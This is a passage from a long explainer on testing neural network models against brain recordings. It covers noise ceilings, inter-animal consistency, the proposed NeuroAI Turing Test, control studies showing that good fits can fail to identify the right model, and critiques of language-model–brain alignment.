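Feather and colleagues advise modellers to use the most restrictive comparison that suits their question, because it will distinguish best between models. They also report that regression and RSA have mostly agreed on which kinds of network better fit recordings from visual cortex, auditory cortex and rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. This agreement makes it less likely that the rankings are an artifact of one method, though both methods could still miss the same differences between models and brains.

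### Brain-Score

Laboratories that use different neurons, images and regressions can't easily compare their results. Brain-Score, a shared platform, addresses this by testing models on the same benchmarks. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes it as a set of quantitative tests, based on data such as neural recordings, with a leaderboard of models. *BrainWideBench*, a newer benchmark, tests how well models trained on recordings from many brain regions predict neural activity and transfer to new animals.

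Leaderboards are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring what people care about once they aim for it. Feather and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened with brain scores, because scores have levelled off or fallen as models have changed, and the largest gains came from real advances in artificial intelligence, such as deeper networks and training without labels. Their evidence suggests that nobody has found a shortcut for raising the scores. It leaves open whether the scores measured the right thing to begin with, since a flawed measure can also level off.

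### Two ceilings

A raw score of 0.6 might be excellent or poor, depending on the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations of the same stimuli to the same animal. The correction described above in effect rescales a score so that the ceiling is 1.

Another standard is inter-animal consistency, or how well one animal's brain responses predict another's. Researchers use monkey A's neurons in place of the model's units, fit the same regression to monkey B's neurons, and correct for noise in the same way. The result usually falls short of the noise ceiling, because brains differ and each recording captures only some of the neurons. Feather and colleagues complain that papers tend to leave these figures to their supplements and describe the whole gap between the model and the noise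 ceiling as progress still to be made. It is odd to expect a model to reach the ceiling if another monkey's neurons can't.

The difficulty is that inter-animal consistency depends on how much data researchers record. In mouse visual cortex, it rose when researchers showed more stimuli. It also rose towards 1 when they extrapolated to larger numbers of neurons, and did so faster for recordings made with Neuropixels (thin silicon probes with many recording sites) than for calcium imaging. As Feather and colleagues note, this is useful guidance for collecting better data.

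If one mouse could predict another almost perfectly given enough recorded neurons, then much of today's shortfall in prediction between mice comes from sparse sampling, not from real differences between them. This would weaken the current standard, because a model at 90% of the measured consistency between mice could be much further from a mouse than that figure suggests. The comparison also favours the model because the regression can use every unit of a network but only the recorded neurons of an animal.

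Feather and colleagues accept that measured consistency is a lower bound on the true value, and that with limited data many models may reach or pass it. They add that a network trained on varied data might pass it for a better reason, because it represents something like the average brain. An average brain can predict an individual better than another individual does, just as the average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than a single guess.

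### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behaviour could pass for a person's. Feather and colleagues extend this test to activity inside the system, and use the differences between individuals to decide how close the match must be. Their definition has four steps.

1. Record a set of animals or people under the same conditions, and run the model under those conditions too.
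2. Choose a measure of how far apart two sets of responses are, such as one based on regression or RSA.
3. Apply it to every pair of animals, which gives a set of brain-to-brain distances. Apply it to the model and each animal in turn, which gives a set of model-to-brain distances.
4. Compare the two sets with a statistical test that makes no assumption about the shape of their distributions, such as a permutation test.

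The model passes if the test shows no significant difference and the average or median model-to-brain distance is not systematically larger than the brain-to-brain distance. The test is run separately for each measure, so a model can pass with regression and fail with RSA.

A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour, because if the two behave differently, some part of the model must be wrong. Feather and colleagues apply the same standard to behaviour, asking whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. A machine that does far better than people would therefore fail. They drop the behavioural requirement for a model of a single region and treat the result as a step towards a larger model. They conclude that no model of the whole brain yet passes.

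A statistical test that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none. If a laboratory records from three monkeys and uses RSA, which gives the same distance in either direction, there are three brain-to-brain distances and three model-to-brain distances. A permutation test pools the six numbers and goes through all 20 ways of labelling three of them "model". Even if every model-to-brain distance is larger than every brain-to-brain distance, one labelling in 20 produces a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.05. Feather and colleagues count a p-value at or above the chosen threshold as no significant difference, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 this test can't reject any model with only three monkeys, however bad the model is.

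The condition on averages should catch a model as bad as that one, but the definition doesn't say how large a gap counts as systematic. With four monkeys there are six brain-to-brain distances, four model-to-brain distances and 210 ways to label them, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. A very poor model would fail, but a moderately wrong one could easily pass. The distances are also not independent, because each animal appears in several of them.

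Small and noisy datasets therefore make the test easier to pass, which gives modellers the wrong incentive. Feather and colleagues blame the datasets, not the test, and want researchers to repeat the test with new stimuli and measures. They also say that science can only rule models out, and a pass here does mean only that the data haven't yet ruled the model out. An equivalence test would be stricter. The modeller would state in advance how much further from the animals her model may lie, and the model would pass only if the data ruled out a larger gap, so poor data would make passing harder.

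### How close models have come

Feather and colleagues collected results from several brain areas and compared the best models with inter-animal consistency.

| Brain area and data | Best models compared with inter-animal consistency |
|---|---|
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, viewing objects | About 90% |
| Human brain scans, natural stimuli | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
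| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex | Close |
| Human auditory cortex, brain scans compared by RSA | Clearly below |
| Macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |

The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is a late stage of the visual pathway, where many neurons respond to particular kinds of object. The dorsomedial frontal cortex is near the top of the brain, towards the front, and that result comes from a study of how animals anticipate what will happen next. Models also fell short of human consistency on language and on predicting how physical scenes unfold.

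The result for macaque IT covers roughly the first 200 milliseconds of the response to a picture, so it mostly concerns the first pass of signals through the visual system. The 90% figures are all ratios of scores, which don't show whether a model would pass the statistical test. Feather and colleagues conclude that the classic object recognition benchmark in monkeys is close to saturated, and that researchers should build new benchmarks instead of trying to gain the last few points. Models that score about the same on a saturated benchmark can still differ on other tests. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models with similar predictions differed when researchers used them to design images that would control monkeys' neurons.

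Mineault describes visual models much less favourably, writing that networks account for only about half of the variance of IT neurons and that brain scores for vision have stayed at similar levels for ten years. Both descriptions can be true because they use different measures. In an invented example, a model's noise-corrected correlation with IT neurons is 0.70, and one monkey predicts another at 0.78. The model then reaches about 90% of inter-animal consistency, making it nearly as good a predictor as a second monkey, but it explains only 49% of the variance, which is the square of its correlation. Whether the unexplained half matters depends on how much of it a better-sampled monkey could predict.

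### Networks trained on the recordings themselves

For most of these scores, researchers first trained a network on a visual task, then used neural data only to fit the mapping from the network to the recorded responses. The alternative is to train the whole network on pairs of stimuli and recorded responses. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* calls the two approaches task-driven and data-driven. It notes that the data-driven approach had produced the best predictions for mice, and cites a study in which training on a task beforehand brought little benefit.

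Brain foundation models extend the data-driven approach to many individuals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that this is possible because the activity of a large population of neurons follows a limited number of shared patterns, which researchers can recover from entirely different subsets of the neurons. The patterns are also similar across individuals, and often across related tasks. A network trained on data from many animals can therefore learn the patterns they have in common and adjust to a new animal with only a little data.

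The best-known example for single neurons is the mouse model of Wang and colleagues, which Weiler calls a digital twin in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. They trained its shared core on eight mice, then fitted it to the MICrONS mouse, whose wiring other researchers later mapped. The network learned from natural video, but it also predicted responses to other types of stimuli, such as moving dots and noise patterns. This result is stronger than an ordinary score because a network that had only memorised the statistics of natural video would have struggled with these stimuli.

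*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also used the MICrONS data and such a foundation model to look for wiring rules. The model was used to estimate each neuron's invariance, meaning how far an image can change without changing the cell's response. In the upper layers of V1, neurons that receive a connection were more invariant than the neurons that send it. Neurons with low invariance also formed more synapses than neurons with high invariance. The model made it practical to characterise enough neurons to find such rules, which cannot be read directly from a network's weights.

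The same study used an inception loop, which tests predictions more severely than held-out images do. The researchers recorded thousands of V1 neurons while mice viewed 5,100 natural images and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to generate new images and recorded the same neurons' responses to them. A model that fit the original responses by luck will tend to fail this test, because the generated images are unlike anything in its training data.

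Meta's TRIBE v2, the model trained on scans of 720 people, works at a much coarser scale, predicting activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that it predicts responses to new stimuli, in new tasks and in people who were not in the training data, several times more accurately than linear encoding models, which predict brain activity as a weighted sum of features of the stimulus. This is a large gain over a simple baseline, but it doesn't show how close the model comes to the noise ceiling. Brain scans are so noisy that a model can be much more accurate than its rivals and still predict a modest share of the raw signal.

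d'Ascoli and colleagues also ran classic experiments on the model in place of people. It reproduced known results, including the regions that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out what this evaluation left out. It didn't test whether neighbouring points in early visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, whether primary auditory cortex is laid out by pitch, or whether the motion area MT+ responds more to moving dots than to still ones. These are among the best-replicated findings in sensory neuroscience.

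TRIBE v2 may not reproduce the visual map well, because it works from visual features averaged across the whole picture, and averaging discards most information about where things are. It could still capture sensitivity to motion, which doesn't depend on position. Anyone using the model to plan an experiment about position in the visual field would need to check the map first, even if the model's overall score is high.

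### Brunton and Mineault on what the models explain

In November 2026 The Journal of Neuroscience published an exchange between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington who builds models of nervous systems and bodies. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether a network that predicts neural responses well helps us understand the brain at all, and whether we can understand the brain without a model of the body. The answers matter to several teams that are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks will keep improving as they are trained on more brain data. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026.

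*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of a workshop, includes a signed statement by Brunton on the importance of the body. Brains evolved together with bodies, she argues, and "coordinating the movement of this body is the ultimate point of neural function". A brain receives input only through the body's senses and affects the world only through muscles and other parts of the body. What an animal perceives next depends on how it moves now. She thinks it is a mistake to picture the brain as a passive engine that forms representations of the world without acting on it.

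From this she draws three principles. Models should include feedback between the animal and its surroundings. They should include the mechanics of the particular body, because a well-built limb reduces the work the nervous system has to do. And they should have modules, which researchers can study separately, model at different levels of detail and fit to different data. Networks fitted to recordings could serve as some of these modules. Her group is connecting a connectome-based model of the fruit fly's nervous system to a simulated body.

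Her argument applies to the scores in this section because in most of these experiments the animal looks at pictures that the experimenter has chosen, often with its head fixed in place. A model could reach the noise ceiling on such data without explaining how the animal decides where to look. The mouse model of Wang and colleagues takes the animal's eye position and running as inputs but doesn't generate them.

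Brunton's argument is weaker when she moves from explaining brains to building intelligence. She notes that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and calls it reasonable to suppose that intelligence may need one. But those systems also share many other features, such as being made of cells, and we can't tell from her observation which ones matter.

Mineault starts from a 2024 hypothesis by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same internal representations because there is only one world to represent. If this held exactly for brains, neuroscientists could wait for artificial intelligence to improve, and its networks would become models of the brain. Mineault thinks it holds only roughly. In the exchange, he argues that researchers should expect convergence by default, which makes the places where capable networks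 and brains diverge a central thing to study. He finds a network that predicts much of the brain's activity useful because it explains the unsurprising part, and what it leaves unexplained points to the brain's own design and constraints.

His blog post lists such divergences. One is that networks miss half of the variance in IT, and larger training sets don't seem to reduce this gap. Muzellec and Kar found another when they reversed the usual regression and predicted the network's units from the neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, so the networks seem to contain dimensions that the brain lacks. Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images did better on the reversed test, which suggests that some of the extra dimensions are fragile features that brains don't use.

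Mineault also discusses how the brain spreads information across its activity. Stringer and colleagues ranked the independent directions in which mouse V1 activity varies, from most to least variance. They found that variance falls off roughly as 1 divided by the rank, so the tenth direction has about a tenth of the variance of the first. They argue that this is close to a critical rate. If variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause abrupt changes in the response, and if it fell faster, the code would carry less information. Other researchers found a similar rate in monkeys. This comes nearer to an explanation than a predictivity score does, because it gives a reason why brain activity has this structure.

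Mineault's case is strongest for networks trained on something other than brain data, because their failures are informative. It is harder to apply to brain foundation models, because a network trained on recordings can learn the brain's peculiarities, which closes the gap between its predictions and the data without revealing where the peculiarities come from. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts such models with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which predicted the impulse's shape and also explained it, as sodium rushing in quickly and potassium flowing out slowly.

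Brunton and Mineault disagree less than the framing of a debate suggests, since Brunton's objection is about which data to collect and Mineault's argument is about what to do with a model's errors. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by fitting a model to recordings from animals that watch passively, then checking whether it predicts the same neurons while the animals move about and choose what to look at. If it did, the model's lack of a body would matter less for that brain region than Brunton expects. If most of its errors appeared when the animals moved, Mineault's method would suggest modeling the body next.

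Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that AI models were not built to explain the brain and proposes that researchers treat them as biologists treat flies or mice, as things to perturb and modify. In one technique, brain-tuning, researchers adjust a language model so that its internal activity lies closer to brain activity recorded during a natural task. A good fit to similar recordings is then unsurprising and provides little evidence about mechanism. That evidence has to come from experiments on the tuned model that predict something new about the brain.

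## Experiments on whether a good fit identifies the right model

Nobody knows the true model of any large brain region, so researchers can't check directly whether the model that fits best is the right one. They can instead treat a system they already understand as the brain and see whether the usual analyses give the right answer. They can also test whether control models that should fail fit real recordings just as well.

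### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers such as the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, so Jonas and Kording could check whether each method's conclusions were right. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

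They first analyzed the chip's wiring with an algorithm for finding cell types in a connectome, which sorted the transistors in one region into several groups. The groups reflected different roles in the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Next they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game. These belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, which that game happened to need and the other two did not, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

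Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of them had a direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future. They correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

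The most successful analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns over time. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing that they exist explains little about how the chip runs a program.

These methods were poor at suggesting a model of the chip. The study is less informative about how well recordings can test an already proposed model, because none of the analyses began with one. Jonas and Kording think testing would be reasonably easy if anyone could guess the right structure. They also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, because brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a processor. That would make the tuning of single cells more informative, though they add that this specialisation could be an illusion. They simulated only the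 start of three games, and simpler programs written for the purpose might have isolated one computation at a time.

### One artificial network in place of a brain

A fairer trial of the neural test includes the right model among the candidates. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran this trial with object-recognition networks in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They had noticed that networks of very different designs scored almost the same on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of scores across networks was below 0.03. In the fourth, V1, networks with known V1 properties built in scored clearly higher. The similar scores meant either that the designs were equally good models or that the method could not tell them apart.

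Han and colleagues used six networks. Three were convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across an image. One was recurrent, so its activity feeds back into earlier stages. Another was a transformer, which uses attention to let each patch of an image influence every other patch. The last, an MLP-Mixer, combines information across patches in a different way. One network at a time stood in for the brain. Han and colleagues recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processed 3,200 images, then fitted all six networks to those recordings. The candidate with the same design as the stand-in had usually started training from different random weights, much as two monkeys' brains differ. The recordings contained no noise, which made the problem easier than in any real experiment.

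With the regression that Brain-Score uses, the correct design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers in three of the networks. The recurrent network sometimes scored highest on recordings from ResNet18, a convolutional network with no feedback. A neuroscientist who saw that result in a brain region might conclude that the region relies on feedback. Researchers have used a similar comparison as part of an argument for feedback in the monkey visual system.

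Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to representational similarity analysis and involves no fitted mapping. CKA ranked the correct design first every time, sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when they recorded every unit instead of 3,000.

Real candidate lists don't include an exact copy of the brain, so Han and colleagues then removed the exact match. They tested whether the right family would score higher on average, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. Across 54 layers from three target networks, the family averages did not differ significantly in 15 layers with CKA, or in 10 with regression. They did differ in most layers, but the scores of individual networks overlapped a great deal, so a modeller who tested one network from each family could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

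The networks were also easier to tell apart using photographs and pictures of synthetic objects than using images of texture and noise. This was true even in early layers, although Brain-Score used texture and noise images for the early visual areas. Part of the difference may be due to the number of images, since there were only 135 of texture and noise and at least 3,000 of each other kind.

Han and colleagues suspect that regression scores can reveal little more about a network's design than they already do. One of their networks, AlexNet, predicted monkey neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. If a perfect match in design scores no higher than this, a better model of the monkey may not score higher either.

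### Why a flexible mapping predicts better and separates worse

Noise makes identifying the right model harder, and Avitan and Golan (2025) included it in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They worked with human behaviour because realistic noise is easier to simulate for single choices than for thousands of neurons. Their dataset contains 4.7 million choices in which people saw three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

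The trial had four steps.

1. Take the last layer of each of 20 vision networks and fit a linear mapping that best predicts people's choices. The two images that the mapped network represents as most similar form a pair, and the third is the odd one out.
2. Add randomness to each network's choices until they vary as much as people's do. On 1,000 test triplets, the majority answer matched a left-out person's answer 67.8% of the time.
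3. Let one network generate a set of artificial choices, as if it were the human population.
4. Fit all 20 networks to those choices from scratch and see which one predicts new choices best.

The network that generated the data should fit them best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training trials, and less than half the time with 100,000. The rate levelled off just below 80%, even with 4.2 million trials. Adding ten more networks to the comparison lowered it to about 70%. Reducing every network to the same number of features, so that none had more weights to fit, did not help.

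A version of OpenAI's CLIP often fit the data best when another network had generated them. Networks whose representations had to change a lot to match people were the hardest to identify as the source of the data. This is probably because the fitting procedure penalises large changes, and the source network has to relearn its large change from limited data. A rival that started closer to human judgements has less to learn.

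Avitan and Golan then varied the mapping's flexibility. For a network with 1,000 units in its last layer, the strictest version fits no weights, and the next fits 1,000, one per unit. A third fits 10,000, and the most flexible fits a million, which lets it mix any unit with any other. Each increase in flexibility improved predictions of people's choices but made it harder to identify the network that had generated the artificial data.

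Both effects have the same cause. A flexible mapping, like the regressions used on neurons, can amplify a signal that a network represents only faintly. If two networks contain much the same information but emphasise different parts of it, the mapping amplifies in both networks whatever people care about, so both predictions improve and become more alike. Only information that one network has and the other lacks can then distinguish them, and networks trained on similar photographs may differ little in the information they contain.

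Fitting can make two networks much harder to tell apart. In an invented example, network A matches 52% of people's choices without fitting and network B matches 45%, and fitting raises these to 65.0% and 64.8%. If each network gets its own set of test trials, the first gap reaches twice its standard error with about 400 trials per network, while the second needs more than 450,000.

A recovery rate near 80% is still far better than the 5% expected from guessing, so a flexible comparison with enough data does provide evidence. But the rate applies only when the right model is one of the 20, which is never true of a real comparison with people. Avitan and Golan also caution that their figures come from one behavioural task and can't show how severe the trade-off is for neural recordings.

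### Language models and what simple controls explain

Researchers have used the most rigorous controls to test comparisons between language models and the brain. The most cited study, by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. OpenAI's GPT2-XL fitted best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that could be explained given the noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction.

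Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this result to how the data had been divided. In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The 2021 study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage could end up in different sets. Brain signals drift slowly, so the activity recorded for neighbouring sentences is similar whatever they mean. A model can score well just by treating neighbours as similar.

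Hadidi and colleagues built a control model that does only this and contains no information about language. It matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. It also accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the main dataset, over half in the second and nearly all in the third.

They then kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training data. The control's fit fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's fit also fell but stayed above zero. Models that predict the next word no longer consistently beat models that use the words on both sides of a gap. In two of the datasets, the layers of GPT2-XL that had fitted best now fitted worst. Models that take account of context still beat fixed lists of word meanings, as they had in the original results.

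In an earlier paper by the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined how much of GPT2-XL's fit remained once the data were properly divided. They first tested an untrained copy of the model, whose good fit had led to speculation that the transformer design is itself brain-like. Two simple features, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for 98% and 100% of that fit in the dataset's two experiments. For the trained model, those features plus a fixed representation of each word accounted for 81% and 90%. The trained model explained only about 3% of the raw variance, so these percentages are shares of a small amount. Feghhi and colleagues allow that complex features might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

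Samuel Nastase, who fits similar models to brain recordings, reviewed a preprint of the 2026 paper in *Open reviews* (2025), on his website. He agreed that random splits are a mistake for this kind of data and undermine the disputed results, but he mainly worried that readers would take the criticism as a verdict on the whole approach. Most of the papers he checked had kept blocks of data together or tested on new stories. He pointed out that another group had found the link between next-word prediction and fit in about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The three disputed datasets have ten, five and five people, and two of them use short, artificial reading material. In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues list unaffected studies and say the paper should not be read as "a blanket critique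 of the field".

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) tests whether any network trained to fill in missing items would fit the brain. Networks trained this way on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest network trained on text scored 0.23, so exposure to language matters. The comparison doesn't show what the networks learned from text that improved their fit, but Feghhi and colleagues' results suggest that much of it could be the meanings of individual words.

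### L-PACT's four gates

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) introduced a much stricter test, L-PACT, and applied it to existing recordings of people following stories, a podcast or films. Two of the three main datasets come from electrodes inside the skull and the third from MEG. A model must pass each of the test's four gates, so a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. Jia also counted how many comparisons would have looked positive under a looser rule.

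| Gate | What the model must do | Comparisons that look positive under a looser rule | Comparisons that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Beat both a simple baseline and the best control | 196 of 414 beat the baseline | 0 |
| Relations | Match the pattern across recording sites better than any control does | 1,224 of 2,304 have some similarity | 0 |
| Mechanism removal | Lose accuracy selectively when one feature, such as the predictability of a word, is removed | 2,710 of 4,320 lose some accuracy | 0 |
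| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings | 809 reach a quarter of it | 0 |

The controls included random features, the model's own features shifted in time, and features computed after shuffling the words. Jia combined the results into 146 final comparisons, and in every one the controls explained the apparent match.

Jia also ran positive controls to check that a model could pass the test. One control used brain activity from one recording run as the "model" of another run. In the dataset of people watching films, it passed the relations gate on all nine summary measures. A simulation with a strong artificial signal passed all four gates. But in the podcast dataset, a model made from one person's brain activity failed when tested against another person's.

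The positive controls show that L-PACT can detect strong structure, but not that it could detect an effect as weak as a language model's is likely to be. Runs from the same person's brain should agree with each other far better than any model agrees with a brain. The brain-derived model also only had to beat a version of itself with the recording sites shuffled, whereas the language models had to beat the best of several controls. Jia lists eight kinds of control. If a model and eight controls differed only by chance, the model would come first one time in nine.

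Coverage was also narrow, with 134 of the 146 final comparisons coming from the MEG dataset and only six from each of the other two. The language models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters. Jia, the sole author, reanalysed processed data and collected no new recordings. Jia limits the conclusion to the models and data tested, and acknowledges that strict controls can absorb some genuine language-related activity.

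A month later, Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested eight models on the same three datasets and reported a milder result. This time 67 of 432 comparisons passed a version of the prediction gate, all in the two datasets recorded with electrodes inside the skull. Averaged by participant, though, the models still did worse than the best control in all three datasets. The paper also compared the models with each of five kinds of control separately, so that they didn't have to beat the best of several. On average, the models beat only one kind, by 0.0023 in correlation.

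The low raw scores limit what either paper can show. The participants' average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.006 in one dataset, 0.003 in another and almost exactly zero in the MEG data. Jia describes positive predictions as widespread, but 5,541 of 11,232 scores were above zero, about as many as a useless model would get. Since these models barely predicted the recordings, the analysis can't establish whether strict controls would also explain the larger fits that other groups have reported.

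### Making the test harder to pass by accident

Avitan and Golan's trade-off suggests using a stricter mapping, but a mapping can be too strict. Two monkeys' brains don't match neuron for neuron, so a comparison that allowed no adjustment could reject one monkey's brain as a model of another's. Avitan and Golan suggest letting the mapping vary only in ways that biology or differences between individuals would justify. Before an experiment, a laboratory can generate artificial data from each candidate model, with realistic noise, and choose a mapping that still identifies the model that produced the data. This would also show whether the planned amount of data is too small to be worth collecting.

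*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes that a model of the visual system should reproduce how each brain region relates to all the others, in addition to fitting each region individually. A model that fits V1 and IT equally well but gets the relation between them wrong would fail this test.

Researchers can test a model without a fitted mapping if its parts correspond to real cells. *pyRMV* (Dictus, Subert and colleagues, 2026) describes software that directly compares a mouse V1 model's predictions with measured properties, such as firing rates and how often cells connect. Each test returns a pass or a fail for a stated hypothesis instead of adding to a single score. This makes it easier to see what a model gets wrong, but a task-trained network with no counterpart to a particular cell type can't make some of the predictions.

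Researchers can also choose stimuli that better separate the models. If two models predict the same response to 95 of 100 random images, only the other five can help separate them. Avitan and Golan recommend designing trials on which the models disagree as much as possible. In an example for vision from Han and colleagues, a network built from small local filters and one that connects every part of an image should differ in how distant parts of a picture affect each other, so an experimenter could vary two distant parts and record whether they interact. However, images designed to separate two models may be unlike anything the animal normally sees, and both models may fail on them.

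The most demanding remedy is to predict the result of a change before making it. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in studies of behaviour in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, a reply to a study which found that language models generate more text on the reasoning problems that take people longer. Harder problems could slow both down for unrelated reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that people and models use the same method. If a theory says that a particular step causes the delay, researchers can alter that step and check whether the delay changes as predicted.

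The microprocessor study shows why researchers have to make a prediction before they intervene. Jonas and Kording intervened on every transistor, but they had no model to test, and the results suggested that some parts of the chip were each devoted to a single game. Someone who proposed that a certain group of transistors adds numbers could have predicted that disabling it would stop every program that needs addition and leave the others running. Jonas and Kording note that their lesions would have meant much more if they had also controlled the code the chip was running. Jia likewise asks for manipulations of specific mechanisms, registered before the experiment.

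Researchers can rarely switch off a chosen circuit in a healthy person, but they can alter a model freely. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training one version of a language model to keep its fit to brain scans and another to lose it. The second version predicted brain activity much worse, especially in language regions. Comparing the two versions' language abilities can test whether those abilities depend on the features that predict brain activity. This comparison tests only the model, so researchers would still need an experiment on people to find out whether the brain depends on the same features.

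## Networks trained on a task and then compared with the brain

Most of the networks in these control studies were task-trained. For each one, the modeller chose an architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), a task and a learning rule, trained the network without brain data, and then measured how well it predicted neural activity.

Training a network on a task appeals to modellers because they don't have to guess how the brain solves it. *Comparing experimental neural activity to trained neural networks*, a page from Omri Barak's laboratory at the Technion, contrasts this approach with the usual practice of studying a brain area in pieces. Knowing how neurons in the visual cortex respond to simple striped patterns, for instance, doesn't ensure that researchers know how they respond to natural scenes. Barak's group also raises the main difficulty with this approach, which is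 that artificial networks are so unlike brains in detail that it isn't clear whether to compare single neurons, connections or the dynamics of whole populations.

### Object recognition and the monkey's visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) reported the founding result in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs or boats, on an unrelated natural background.

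The task was hard because the objects varied in position, size and orientation. When this variation was small, simple models of early visual cortex came close to human accuracy, and so did a sample of neurons from V4, the area that supplies most of IT's cortical input. When it was large, only the IT neurons matched human accuracy. Almost every candidate model would have passed an easy version of the task, as one would expect from Cao and Yamins's later contravariance principle.

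Yamins and colleagues then generated 5,935 convolutional networks of one to three layers. Each had 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. The filter weights were random, so training at this stage meant searching for good settings and fitting a linear classifier to the network's outputs. They chose 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for accuracy at naming the object's category, and 1,876 by searching directly for a good fit to the IT recordings.

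In all three groups, the networks that categorised objects better also predicted the responses of IT neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among the randomly chosen networks and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy, although the search for accuracy used no neural data. The best networks from that search predicted IT responses as well as the best ones from the search for neural fit. However, the search for neural fit did not find networks that categorised objects as well as those from the search for accuracy. No single setting correlated with neural fit nearly as strongly as accuracy did.

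Next, Yamins and colleagues combined such networks into a four-layer one, which they selected using objects and backgrounds that differed from those in the test images. It matched human accuracy on those images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it was the best predictor of V4, at 51.7%. The selection did not involve V4, so the match between the order of the layers and the order of the brain areas is stronger evidence than the IT score alone.

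Yamins and colleagues also tested an ideal observer, a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas would call an oracle model. It does the task perfectly, but it predicted IT much less well than the network did and explained effectively none of the variance in V4. Yamins and colleagues concluded that task performance and a layered architecture work together and that neither is enough alone.

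The architecture came from ideas about the visual cortex, so its design used some knowledge of the brain before the network was trained on the task. The two scores also share a weakness, because the classifier and the regression both take a weighted sum of the same output units. A network with a richer set of outputs might therefore improve on both scores without working any more like a brain. Researchers raised a similar objection years later in the dispute over grid cells.

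### When better classifiers stopped fitting better

For some years, engineers seemed to be improving models of the visual cortex simply by improving image recognition. Early work with Brain-Score found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's ability to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The correlation was weaker among the best networks, and it did not continue as image recognition improved.

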